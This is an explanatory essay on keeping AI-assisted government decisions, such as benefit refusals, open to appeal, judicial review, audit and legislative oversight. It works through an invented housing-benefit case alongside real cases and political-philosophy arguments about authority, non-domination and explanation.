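# Keeping binding decisions made with AI assistance open to democratic review

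## What a reviewable decision is

Public bodies decide who receives a benefit, who may enter a country, how long a convicted person stays in prison and which organisations keep their grants. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, score applicants, recommend outcomes or draft letters. A decision is *reviewable* when a body outside the agency can establish what the decision was, who made it, on what grounds and under what authority, and can then correct it. People disagree about how much of this a democracy needs and how much expense and delay it should accept in return, but they disagree less about how review works.

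### From statute to appeal

In this invented example, an adult qualifies by statute for a monthly housing supplement if household income over the past three months stays below a set limit. One-off payments such as back pay do not count as income. The statute gives the head of the agency the power to decide claims, and the head delegates it to claims officials. A warehouse worker applies in March. The agency's AI system reads her payroll data, treats back pay from her employer as ordinary wages, puts her over the limit and recommends refusal. An official approves the recommendation without opening the payroll data. This is *rubber-stamping*, which means approving an AI system's output without examining whether it is right. Two days later the agency informs the worker by letter that her income exceeds the limit, her claim has failed and she has thirty days to appeal.

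That refusal is a *binding decision*, because someone holding public power has changed her legal position whether or not she agrees. If the thirty days pass without an appeal, the refusal stands despite its mistake. A housing charity that ran the same software and told her she probably did not qualify would not have changed her legal position. The claims official is the *responsible official*, the identifiable person or office that counts in law as the maker of the decision and must answer for it. This is true even though the official acted in haste, because nobody delegated any power to the software.

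She appeals. The tribunal asks the agency for the payroll data and the calculation, finds the arrears, removes them, and replaces the refusal with an award backdated to March. The correction depends on a reason specific enough to dispute, a file that shows which payments the system counted, and a body with the power to change the outcome. Without the file, the tribunal would have an income figure but no way to tell where it came from.

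*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a legal article on AI and American government, distinguishes two things that an outsider may fail to find out: why the decision came out as it did ("decisional scrutability") and which official or institution is responsible for it ("responsibility scrutability"). An agency can supply either without the other. The worker might get a letter signed by a named official who doesn't know how the system reached its figure, or a complete printout of a calculation that no official will take responsibility for.

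### Accountability and the bodies that review

People use "accountability" loosely, for qualities as different as honesty and good service. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*, which makes it possible to check whether an official is accountable. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the worker's case, the agency is the actor and the tribunal is the forum.

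Publishing the source code of its income calculator would make the agency more transparent, but Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Nor does he count consulting claimants before a system is launched, because accountability concerns conduct that has already taken place. He does require that consequences be possible, but they need not be formal punishment. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, often cannot impose sanctions but still secure redress. They and many audit offices rely on parliament to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency.

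The forums ask different questions, and someone who wants a particular mistake put right needs to know which of them can do it.

An *appeal on the merits* goes to a tribunal or a senior official, who asks whether the decision was correct and can re-examine the facts and replace the agency's decision with their own. This is the review that gets the warehouse worker her money, but she has to start it, it usually covers only her claim, and it can be very slow. *Technology and Public Law* (Ng, 2025) reports that the average wait in US social security cases was over 605 days in 2017, and that 10,000 claimants died that year before their hearing.

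In *judicial review*, a court examines whether a decision was legal, asking whether the official had the power to decide, followed the required procedure and reasoned rationally within the statute. If not, the court will usually cancel the decision and send it back to the agency. On questions of fact or expertise, it may show *deference*, accepting the agency's judgement within limits instead of substituting its own. Judicial review is attractive because a ruling about a method can affect everyone to whom the agency applied it. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, an automated system that calculated supposed overpayments of social security, produced wrong or inflated debts for over 600,000 people. As Ng recounts, the Federal Court held in 2019 that the basis for raising the debts was irrational and therefore unlawful.

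Auditors examine a whole caseload or programme. They can sample a thousand refusals and count the errors, including those in the cases of people who never appealed, and they can test whether an agency follows its own rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, compared 23 civilian agencies' lists of their own AI uses with federal guidance, interviewed officials and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Fifteen of those agencies had lists that lacked required information or did not match the guidance. Audits pay claimants nothing, but one could help the warehouse worker by leading the agency to stop counting arrears as wages.

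*Legislative oversight* is the only one of the four in which the forum can also change the law. A committee can summon the minister and demand an explanation, and the legislature can then rewrite the definition of income, forbid a use of AI or withdraw the money for it. But committees have limited attention and will rarely look at a single claim unless it has become a scandal.

All these bodies need material from stages well before the refusal. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, took the idea of reviewability from English administrative law, where judges treat a decision as a process that begins before the moment of choice and extends to its effects. They argue that explaining the AI model is often too narrow, because the fault may lie in the agency's purpose for using the model or in assumptions made while designing it. In the arrears error, for example,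 the model might read every payslip correctly and the agency still refuse the wrong people, because somebody left the exclusion for back pay out of the specification.

### Where AI enters the chain

An *AI-assisted decision* is one that a human formally makes after an AI system has sorted, scored, recommended or drafted something that bears on it. An *automated decision* takes effect without meaningful human involvement. Ng draws much the same contrast between machine-assisted and machine-made decisions, while Cobbe and colleagues use "automated decision-making" for both. The distinction depends heavily on what counts as "meaningful" involvement, and the legal line is hard to draw.

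Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system on the automated side of that line. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, treated discrepancies in the data as evidence of fraud and triggered a default finding against the person. According to Ng, it falsely accused more than 40,000 residents between 2013 and 2015, with an error rate of 93 per cent. The agency seized tax refunds, took money from wages and imposed penalties of four times the sum owed. In a 2017 settlement, it agreed to stop using the automated functions without human review, which moved its fraud findings, at least on paper, from automated to AI-assisted.

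The technology matters as well as the position of the human, because a reviewer has to look for mistakes in different places.

The oldest form is a set of fixed rules in computer code. Programmers translate the statute into instructions, and the software applies them identically to every claim. If the programmers forget the exclusion for back pay, the software will wrongly count back pay for every claimant who received it, and a reviewer who can read the code can find the line responsible. Some people would not call this AI, but a refusal has the same effect on the claimant.

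Risk scores come from machine learning, in which a system infers its own rules from past cases. Ng's examples include Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which picks out child welfare cases with a high probability of serious injury or death, and COMPAS, which some American judges consult to see how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The housing agency might use a fraud score to choose which claims to investigate. A reviewer may not find a faulty line of code, because the score reflects patterns in old data. Any bias in the old decisions can pass into the new ones.

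Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret writing, can classify documents, summarise a file or draft a refusal letter. A summary of the worker's claim might be accurate in every sentence but leave out the payslip entry marked "arrears", and an official who reads only the summary will not learn that the entry exists. A model drafting a refusal letter can also give plausible grounds that nobody relied on when deciding to refuse.

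Agents are AI systems that take a series of steps towards a goal with little or no prompting between steps. In the housing agency, an agent might write to the employer for a missing payslip, wait ten days, record the lack of a reply and close the claim. Cobbe and colleagues note that an automated process may lead directly to further action, perhaps by connecting to other automated systems. An agent may make a dozen such connections, and the step that in practice settles the claim, such as choosing a ten-day deadline, may be one that nobody at the agency thought of as a decision.

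### How much of this governments do

The United States federal government publishes an inventory of its AI uses. The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires each agency to list its uses at least once a year, with exemptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies and labels 445 of those uses "high-impact", according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Caputo, citing the inventory itself, gives the same two figures.

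The larger number includes projects that agencies have not yet launched and others that they have already retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the uses in deployment or pilot at 1,818, about half of the total. Growth is even harder to judge. GovExec reports a rise of 105 per cent from 1,757 uses in 2024, whereas FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* implies a higher 2024 total of roughly 2,100. Part of the increase reflects a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mostly because it began to list research uses that it had previously left out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) would have lowered the count, because it let agencies certify some common commercial products collectively instead of listing each use, unless the use was high-impact.

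OMB's "high-impact" label is closer to the subject of binding decisions. It applies when an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights, safety, or access to government programmes and services. The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to qualify, including the adjudication of benefits, the detection of benefit fraud, and risk assessments in sentencing or immigration. For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, provide human oversight and, when appropriate, give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI function unless it has a waiver from its chief AI officer.

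Whether a use counts as high-impact therefore depends largely on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision, and agencies judge that for themselves. FedScoop found 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact that agencies had ruled were not, often because they said the AI was not a principal basis for the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, said that whether AI forms *part* of a decision would be a much easier line to apply. The federal personnel office has since explained how it reads the test in recruitment, without adding to OMB's requirements. Its guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), tells agencies to ask what actually justifies a decision. If an official independently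 reviews the record and decides on that basis, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis, and with such a review even résumé screening is usually not high-impact. If officials approve the output without reviewing the underlying record themselves, it is a principal basis, whatever the written procedure. By that reasoning the warehouse worker's refusal would count as high-impact, since nobody opened the payroll data.

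The figure of 445 is therefore a poor proxy for the number of systems that shape binding decisions. The Department of Veterans Affairs' 215 high-impact entries include a voice bot for call centres. But OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that run only on human-defined rules, and Ng puts welfare data-matching systems in that category. A US system like Robodebt could bind hundreds of thousands of people without appearing in the inventory.

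### The invented agency in numbers

A list of uses also does not show how many people each system affects or how often it is wrong. One entry may cover a tool used on a dozen files or a million. The housing agency example can show the arithmetic, but its figures are illustrative and do not estimate the error rate of any real system.

In a year the agency's AI system recommends 10,000 refusals. Of these, 9,400 are right and 600 are wrong because the claimant qualifies under the statute on the true facts. The error rate is 6 per cent, far below the one Ng reports for MiDAS. This example excludes claims that the system wrongly recommends for approval.

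Every recommendation goes to an official, who can approve it or depart from it (an *override*). The 600 are therefore wrong recommendations, and they become wrong refusals only if an official approves them. How many become wrong refusals, and how many of those the agency or a reviewing body later corrects, depends on what officials check, what the agency discloses in its letters, who appeals and whether anyone examines the caseload as a whole. The warehouse worker is one of the 600, and her letter, with its single sentence about income, looks exactly like the letters sent to the 9,400.

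## Why democracies require review, and the case against

After finding 600 wrong recommendations, the housing agency could pay for the files, letters and hearings that let people like the warehouse worker overturn a refusal, or it could spend the same money on a better system and cut the 600 to 200. If only outcomes mattered, the agency could calculate which option was better, and it would often be the better system. Political philosophers have offered at least four arguments for keeping decisions open to review even when the better system would produce better outcomes. The arguments start from different premises, and some that seem to support human decision-makers actually support something else.

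### Power that somebody granted

An excellent tax adviser may know exactly what her neighbours owe, but she has no right to collect it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, separates competence from authority in the same way. He asks whether power serves a justified aim, whether those who hold it keep within proper limits and procedures, and whether they have the right to exercise it at all. On his account that right comes from the people subject to the power, who typically confer it through democratic processes. For a public agency, the argument runs like this:

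1. Someone may rightfully exercise power over others only if those others have authorised it, which in a democracy they usually do through elected representatives.
2. The representatives grant power to particular offices, for particular purposes and within limits.
3. They have made no such grant to an AI system or to the company that built it.
4. Therefore, when a system's output settles a claim and no authorised official has really decided it, the decision lacks authority, even if it is correct.

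Lazar supports the first premise by appealing to equality. An official with power over a thousand claimants stands above them, but if her power depends on their authorisation, they have some power over her too. He also appeals to self-determination. Norms and institutions shape what people can do, though nobody chose them as a whole, and a community that authorises its rulers has at least some control over those norms and institutions.

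The second premise has a counterpart in American law. Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide an agency's use of delegated power, and must be extremely explicit when delegating a question of major significance.

A breach of the third is easy to overlook because the paperwork usually stays in order. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Before such tools existed, no individual could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions except through legislation or the courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, the firm that owns COMPAS, can do so by telling engineers to prefer one understanding of fairness to another. A judge still signs each order, but no voter or legislature authorized the chief executive to influence who goes to jail.

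Some philosophers reject the first premise and hold that the right to exercise power comes from using it wisely. The usual reply is that expertise does not confer authority. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses David Estlund's phrase "expert/boss fallacy" to argue that even an agent that demonstrably produces better policies has not thereby shown that it has the right to govern.

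A more practical objection is that democracies already give power to people nobody elected, such as central bankers and regulators. Rost answers that this works because a legislature can monitor the body, assess its performance and take the power back. That answer is sound, but it also shows that the authorisation argument gives little reason to object to machines as such. If parliament enacts that the software's income figure is final, the third premise is false and the warehouse worker can no longer complain that nobody granted the power. Caputo suggests that legislators might mark some areas as non-delegable, but his examples are the military use of autonomous AI and thresholds for critical risks, which are very different from housing benefit. Lazar would still object to the statute on the income figure, because he thinks power needs limits, known rules and a chance to contest it, as well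 as authority. He also allows that overwhelming moral importance can sometimes excuse acting without authority, so even where the authorisation argument succeeds, it provides a strong reason rather than an absolute bar.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) makes a related claim about what people will accept, arguing that good performance does not bring recognition. Abiri takes social media as proof. Platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should set the conditions for speech. This is weaker evidence for Lazar's claim, because what people accept can differ from what is rightful. For example, people who get their benefits on time might be quite content with a system that nobody authorised.

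### Power that nobody can contest

Philip Pettit's argument applies even to power that someone properly granted. Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, defines freedom as the absence of domination. As Rost explains, one agent dominates another by having an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily, whether or not the agent ever uses it. A servant with a kindly master is unfree on this view, because the master could turn harsh tomorrow and the servant could do nothing about it. For public decisions, the argument becomes:

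1. People are unfree if someone else has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in their lives, even if that capacity goes unused.
2. Public bodies have the capacity to interfere, for example by stopping a benefit or jailing a defendant.
3. That capacity counts as controlled only if citizens share equally in control over those who hold it, which includes effective means of contesting what they do.
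4. Nobody can effectively contest a decision without finding out what it was, who made it and on what grounds.
5. Therefore public power that escapes review dominates the people subject to it, even when officials use it well.

The third premise is needed because every state can jail people. If that power alone counted as domination, every state would dominate its people, and review could not prevent it.

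The fourth premise connects domination to AI. Rost argues that people can contest an interference only if they can tell when it is arbitrary, which requires them to understand roughly as much as those who govern them. His main case is a hypothetical superintelligent authority, where he expects the usual checks to weaken together because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. The gap in understanding between a claimant and an income calculator is much smaller, and a tribunal can redo the sum by hand. But checks can also fail together for more ordinary reasons. If the housing agency discards its payroll data, the appeal, the judicial review and the audit all fail.

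Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, explains why American constitutional theory has not relied on elections alone to give citizens enough control. In a footnote to *Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court proposed that courts should generally trust the legislature on economic matters but look harder at laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities", whom prejudice may shut out of ordinary politics. The legal scholar John Hart Ely later built a theory of judicial review on that footnote. Katyal extends that theory to AI, arguing that people missing from the training data or the design process are in a similar position to people whom the majority disregards.

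Katyal's main example is a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities. After a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm, her Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000, and she could no longer stay in the family home. She sued, and the court held that the contractor's failure to supply any information about the algorithm's factors or any individual rationale for the result created an "unacceptable risk" of arbitrary and mistaken deprivation. On Katyal's account, the ruling rested on that risk, not on proof that $72,000 was the wrong figure. This is close to Pettit's idea that the problem is what the powerful are free to do.

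The argument for review may seem abstract to a defendant jailed awaiting trial. If an algorithm predicts who will return for trial better than a judge does, a court that follows it can release more people without more of them absconding. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared algorithmic predictions with judges' decisions in bail cases, and Caputo cites it as evidence that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges. Such comparisons are difficult because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and even a perfect prediction leaves open how much risk justifies locking someone up. But the case for review shouldn't rest on these doubts, because some algorithms surely do predict better than some officials.

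In a hypothetical court, judges would detain 1,000 people and an algorithm would detain 800, with the same number of missed hearings. Rejecting the algorithm in the name of non-domination would mean jailing 200 more people to uphold a principle about control. Few would accept that, and Pettit's argument does not require it. The court can use the algorithm and let each of the 800 people challenge the result. The accuracy objection threatens the claim that a judge must make the prediction. It has little force against review, which costs money and takes time but does not usually make the prediction worse.

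The argument that an algorithm is accurate also depends on an error rate that someone outside the agency has been able to check. Michigan relied on MiDAS for two years although nearly all of the system's fraud findings were wrong.

### Reasons that people can assess

Lazar's main argument starts from explanation. He imagines a state that uses its power for good ends while making it strictly impossible for citizens to find out whether it is acting within its authority. He thinks it almost true by definition that such a state could not be legitimate. Put formally:

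1. In the absence of overwhelming moral need, power over others is permissible only if those who hold it exercise it legitimately and with proper authority.
2. They meet those standards only if reasonably competent members of the political community can determine that they do.
3. Members of the community can determine this only if the powerful can explain their decisions, including the computer systems they use.
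4. Therefore those who exercise public power with AI owe the community explanations.

The second premise is the controversial one. If the head of the housing agency signed a valid delegation in January, the claims official has the power to decide even if nobody can find the document. Legitimacy might therefore exist without being visible. Lazar replies that accountability is part of legitimacy, and that citizens cannot hold anyone to account for what they cannot see. He adds that limits on power restore equality only if citizens can tell that the limits hold. A critic could grant the first point and still think that a state might be legitimate in some respects that nobody can verify. On that weaker view, explanations are evidence of legitimacy, not part of it. The practical difference is small, because citizens without that evidence have only the agency's word that its power is legitimate.

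For Lazar, the audience for an explanation is the whole political community, and he holds that an explanation has to suit its audience's goals and abilities. The warehouse worker needs to know which payments the agency counted, but a legislator needs to know that the agency counted back pay for everybody, which she can't learn from one worker's payslips.

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) asks when an explanation given to the person affected by a decision is good enough. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and explains that its model has predicted defaults well in the past, and the applicant replies that she does not trust machine learning. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards prevail, but if hers do, anyone with unusual beliefs can veto a careful decision. Binns's solution draws on *public reason*, the political idea that rules binding everyone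 must be justifiable on grounds that all reasonable people could accept. Both the decision-maker's defence of the system and the applicant's objections must rest on such grounds. For example, someone who used to get housing more easily because of his religion would have no valid objection if a fairer system removed that advantage.

Reasonable people also disagree about what reasonable people could accept, and principles that a whole society shares may include its prejudices. Binns leaves the exact content of such principles to deliberation among citizens. In administrative cases, the statute settles much of that content. The worker and the agency can disagree about means-testing and still both read in the statute that one-off payments are not income. A statute provides much less guidance on a fraud score. Binns asks whether a mere correlation is a fair ground for treating someone differently.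 In his insurance example, being a woman may correlate with careful driving without causing it. The housing agency faces the same question if late-night applications happen to correlate with fraud, and it can't settle that question using the definition of income.

Critics say that all this holds machines to a standard that people have never met. An official may refuse a claim because she is tired or dislikes the claimant's accent, without realising it. Two officials may treat identical claims differently. Caputo observes that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people, so an agency may be able to fix a fault in software that it could never fix in its staff. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher reports a sharper version of this criticism from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who suggests that a privileged majority may prefer human officials because it can rely on their bias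 in its favour. Danaher does not endorse the argument, since programmers can build their own biases into code, but he thinks careful design might reduce them.

This objection succeeds against anyone who would accept an official's hunch but reject a documented score, but not against someone who demands reasons for both. Administrative law requires officials, as Caputo notes, to give their true reasons and not plausible justifications made up later. It lets a court test those reasons against the evidence, but it has never tried to inspect officials' brains. An agency can give its true reasons, or fail to, with or without AI, but AI changes the scale of the harm. A prejudiced official harms the people in her caseload, whereas a faulty system can make the same mistake in every office that uses it. The repetition also makes the mistake easier to find, if someone is looking.

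One objection is that the law may already demand enough. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) are the standard reference for this view. Abiri summarises them as setting out conditions under which agencies can use machine learning and still meet requirements for reason-giving and review. The West Virginia case supports them, since the court needed no new doctrine to rule for the claimant. Binns answers a general version of the objection by arguing that legislators cannot foresee how each system will develop, and that a breach of discrimination law, for instance, may come to light only when the agency has to account for the system. Giving that account also forces the agency to specify what the system should achieve and what the system must not do in the process.

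Katyal is less confident about the courts. She cites Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, for the view that constitutional norms only weakly constrain the harms that AI can do to equality, due process and privacy. People struggle to show that anyone has violated their rights, especially when courts defer to the decision-maker. This dispute is about whether claimants can use the existing law, and Coglianese and Lehr could concede much of Katyal's point without giving up their position. Legal continuity doesn't count against Lazar or Binns either. If old rules about notice and reasons can govern new systems, Lazar and Binns help to explain why those rules are worth keeping.

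### Systems that nobody can follow

Suppose now that the housing agency's system is lawful and accurate, but that only a small team of engineers can follow how it works. Danaher calls government through such systems *algocracy*. He is not describing machines that seize power. He means an arrangement in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit the ways in which people can take part. He sets aside the worry that agencies collect data in secret, which he thinks has had plenty of attention, and concentrates on whether human beings can understand the basis of the decisions. His argument is short:

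1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits the scope for both.
3. Therefore such reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher models his argument on Estlund's discussion of *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at reaching them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Danaher thinks the same reasoning tempts governments to defer to algorithms. His illustration is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is space, so that unrelated products sit side by side. This wastes less space and moves stock faster. Workers understand the purpose of the system, but they cannot find anything without directions from the software. Danaher fears that public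 administration could come to depend on algorithms in the same way through small steps, each sensible when proposed.

On the first premise, Danaher says that citizens need not follow every line of code, but they need more than the general idea. In his view, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax system uses to pick out likely evaders, because otherwise the state is not treating them as moral equals. Governments did not meet this demanding standard even before computers, when few pensioners could reconstruct their own pension and few voters could explain a tax code. The premise is more plausible if it requires that some citizens and institutions can follow each part of government and explain it to the rest.

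Danaher supports the second premise by citing trade secrets and official secrecy, machine learning that produces its own rules, and programmers' practice of building new algorithms on top of old ones until nobody understands the whole system. Binns answers that many decision systems use simple, readable models, and that engineers have promising methods for explaining particular outputs of the complex ones. He suggests that an agency's justification may fail if it can say only that a neural network produced the result. The agency would then be responsible for choosing a system it can defend. Danaher accepts that governments could in principle use only understandable systems, but he doubts that commercial and official interests would let them.

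He does not conclude that governments should dismantle the systems, because he holds that legitimacy depends on outcomes as well as procedures. For example, understaffed tax agencies could use algorithms to find evasion that their staff would miss. Lost revenue means worse public services, so there is a moral reason not to resist the systems.

More troubling for the case for democratic review, he doubts that human review can solve the problem. He argues that some systems are too complex for anyone to review. Claimants and judges would depend on experts to explain the rest and would seldom feel able to challenge those explanations, so review would shift power from algorithms to specialists.

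Courts have always depended on doctors and accountants, which Danaher calls a compromise, and not one to cherish. But an expert who gives evidence has less power than one who rules, because the other side can call its own expert and the tribunal can disbelieve both. Often the tribunal also does not need to understand the whole system. To correct the warehouse worker's refusal, it needed the payroll data and a list of the payments the system had counted, not an explanation of how the software read a payslip. Danaher's worry has more force against something like a fraud score, which may rest on hundreds of weak correlations, with no single entry to correct.

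### Capable government and its overseers

Danaher treats incomprehension as a consequence of algorithms, but Caputo thinks the problem is much older. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, an expert agency, because judges and legislators could not keep up with the railways. Their lack of expertise also made the agency hard for them to supervise. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". A government needs sophistication to deal with new technology, but the more sophisticated it becomes, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether it is acting in the public interest. During the deliberations over *Chevron*, a case that depended partly on emissions modelling, Justice John Paul Stevens described his own response to this difficulty: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

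Administrative law responded by demanding records, reasons and disclosure, so that judges could check how an agency had reached a decision without redoing its science. This preserved some accountability, but the requirements piled up. Caputo's example is the recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years and drew 700,000 public comments, and the agency explained the change in a 200-page preamble, though the statute requires a concise statement. This suggests that more procedure does not always mean more accountability, since a citizen who wants to know why the number changed has to search those 200 pages for the answer.

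Caputo reads recent Supreme Court rulings as an attempt to escape the trap by making government simpler. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026) it ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. The second ruling makes it clearer whom voters should blame, but a claimant still does not know why an agency refused her claim. Caputo agrees with the Court about the problem but rejects its solution, which he thinks will leave government less able to do its work.

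He would rather use AI to make complicated government easier to understand. Courts, legislators and members of the public could use it to translate technical material, search large records and identify the assumptions behind an agency's conclusion. In the housing case, an auditor could ask a language model to read all 10,000 files and find refusals that depended on back pay, even where employers had described it in different ways. At present the agency discovers the mistake only if somebody appeals. If the idea works, Danaher's second premise is not inevitable, because the technology that makes decisions harder to follow could also help people understand them.

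Caputo would back the proposal with new legal duties, including a standard dossier on each AI system. He says that agencies and overseers could build the basic version with existing technology if they tested it for each field, but the design has not yet produced results. An auditor who relies on a model's summary may miss what the model left out, just as an official might, so someone has to check a sample of the files by hand.

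A harder problem is that some choices in these systems look technical but depend on value judgements. Caputo himself cites Herbert Simon, the theorist of administration, on what reliance on specialists means for democratic control over such judgements. Binns shows how the problem arises in software. An engineer who wants a model not to discriminate has to write moral and political constraints into it in mathematical form, and people disagree about which constraints are right. Suppose the housing agency investigates everyone with a fraud score above 70. Lowering the threshold to 60 would catch more cheats but also subject more honest families to investigation. Engineers can estimate both numbers, but how many more honest families it is acceptable to investigate for each extra cheat caught is a political question. If the documentation lists the change as "threshold optimisation", an AI system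 that summarises it may accurately report a technical adjustment, and the legislature will not learn that it had a decision to make. Better tools for understanding government therefore help only if someone uses them to ask about the political choices involved.

### Deciding, reviewing and answering

People who call for "human control" of public AI may want a human to make the decision, to be able to review it, or to answer for it. Existing institutions can meet some of these demands without meeting all of them. A speed camera may issue a fine that no human decided on, but the driver can challenge it in court and a police chief has to defend the scheme. A jury is entirely human, but in many countries it gives no reasons for its verdict and nobody can call the jurors to account for it.

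The demand that a human decide has the weakest support. The authorisation argument requires it where the statute gives the decision to an official and does not let her delegate it, but a legislature can change the statute. Pettit's argument does not require it, since an official with unchecked discretion dominates people as much as a machine would. Lazar and Binns ask for explanations, and someone can explain a decision that a machine produced. Danaher's argument comes closest to requiring it because he wants human participation, but he is concerned with citizens' participation in their own government, which a claims official who routinely approves recommendations does not provide.

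European law has nonetheless recognised something like a right to a human decision. The EU's 1995 data protection directive, since replaced, gave people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing. Aziz Huq objects that such a right may protect people less than a right to a well-tested machine decision. Suppose that, in the same set of claims, the housing agency's system wrongly refuses 600 and its officials, working alone, would wrongly refuse 900. A right to a human decision would then lead to 300 more wrong refusals, and it is hard to see how it would benefit those 300 people.

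Huq has the stronger argument wherever there is a correct answer to test against, as there is with income. But a system that is accurate on average can still be consistently wrong about people whose employers label back pay in an unusual way, so the right to a tested system has to come with a right to challenge the result in one's own case. Some decisions also can't be tested this way. When a statute lets an official waive a debt because of hardship, testers can measure whether a system agrees with past officials, but not whether those officials were right. The case for a human who listens and takes responsibility for the judgement is stronger in such decisions, provided that the human actually exercises judgement. Experiments on human oversight give reason to doubt this.

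All four arguments support requiring that a human be able to review the decision. Pettit's does so directly, since review is a large part of what makes power controlled. Lazar and Binns's requires a forum where someone can test the reasons. The argument from authorisation supports review indirectly, because an agency may stay within its granted power unchecked, but only review can establish that it did. Danaher thinks review is insufficient, but a government without it would have even less of the comprehension he wants. Under these arguments, a tribunal could still use AI to sort the evidence, but the final decision should rest with people whom citizens can control, because a claimant would have nobody to persuade if machines only checked one another.

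The demand that a human answer for decisions rests mostly on authorisation. People who grant power must be able to take it back from someone, and Lazar holds that legitimate power includes the possibility of replacing those who misuse it. Software cannot lose an election or explain itself to a committee. The person who answers need not have made each decision, just as a minister need not read every file. But it may be unfair to blame someone for a result that nobody could foresee or control, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. Greater accuracy does not weaken the demand. Even if the housing agency eliminated its 600 mistakes, someone would still have to defend the income limit, the ten-day deadline for a missing payslip and the choice of whom to investigate.

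## Finding where the binding choice is made

Before a reviewing body can hold anyone responsible for a decision, it has to find where the decision was actually made. By law, the claims official makes it, but the official who signed the warehouse worker's refusal contributed only a signature. The refusal resulted from earlier choices by two people who would not have said they were deciding her claim. One left back pay out of the specification, and the other designed a screen that let officials approve a refusal without opening the payroll data.

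### How advice becomes authority

An AI system's output starts as advice that the official is free to ignore. It can become harder to ignore in several ways, and an agency may use all of them without proposing to hand over a decision to the system.

The binding choice can be a threshold that determines whom officials examine. Suppose a housing agency sends claims with a fraud score above 70 to an investigator, who makes a real decision about each one. A claimant who scores 71 may wait two months while the investigator collects bank statements, but one who scores 69 is paid within a week, though no official chose to treat them differently. No one examines a fraudulent claim that scores 40, so the agency never finds out that it was fraudulent. If the agency later retrains the system on the investigators' findings, the data will mostly cover the kinds of people the system already flagged.

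A default has a similar effect later in the process. Suppose the software sends every recommended refusal after 48 hours unless an official objects. If she is off sick for a week, refusals in her queue go out without her review. In a milder version, she must approve each refusal, but approval takes one click, while an override requires a written explanation and a supervisor's signature. She can still disagree, but it takes her a quarter of an hour each time, and her supervisor may be counting how many claims she closes.

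With language models, whoever writes the prompt may also set the criterion. The housing statute applies its limit to income over three months taken together. If the prompt writer asks the model to flag anyone whose income exceeded the limit "in any month", a claimant with one good month and two bad ones will fail a test that parliament never enacted. The official sees only the label "over income". American officials who terminated humanities grants in 2025 also relied on a chatbot prompt to sort them. Labels in training data can likewise change what a risk score measures. If the agency's old files label every recovered overpayment as "fraud", including those caused by the agency's own mistakes, the score will partly predict whom the agency is likely to overpay by mistake.

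Drafting a decision is more than clerical help because the draft also supplies reasons. An official who receives a finished letter refusing a benefit can correct a name and soften the tone in a minute. To award the benefit, she has to discard the letter, work out her own grounds and write them up. Because the letter was written before she had formed a view, nobody can later tell from it whether she ever held the reasons it gives.

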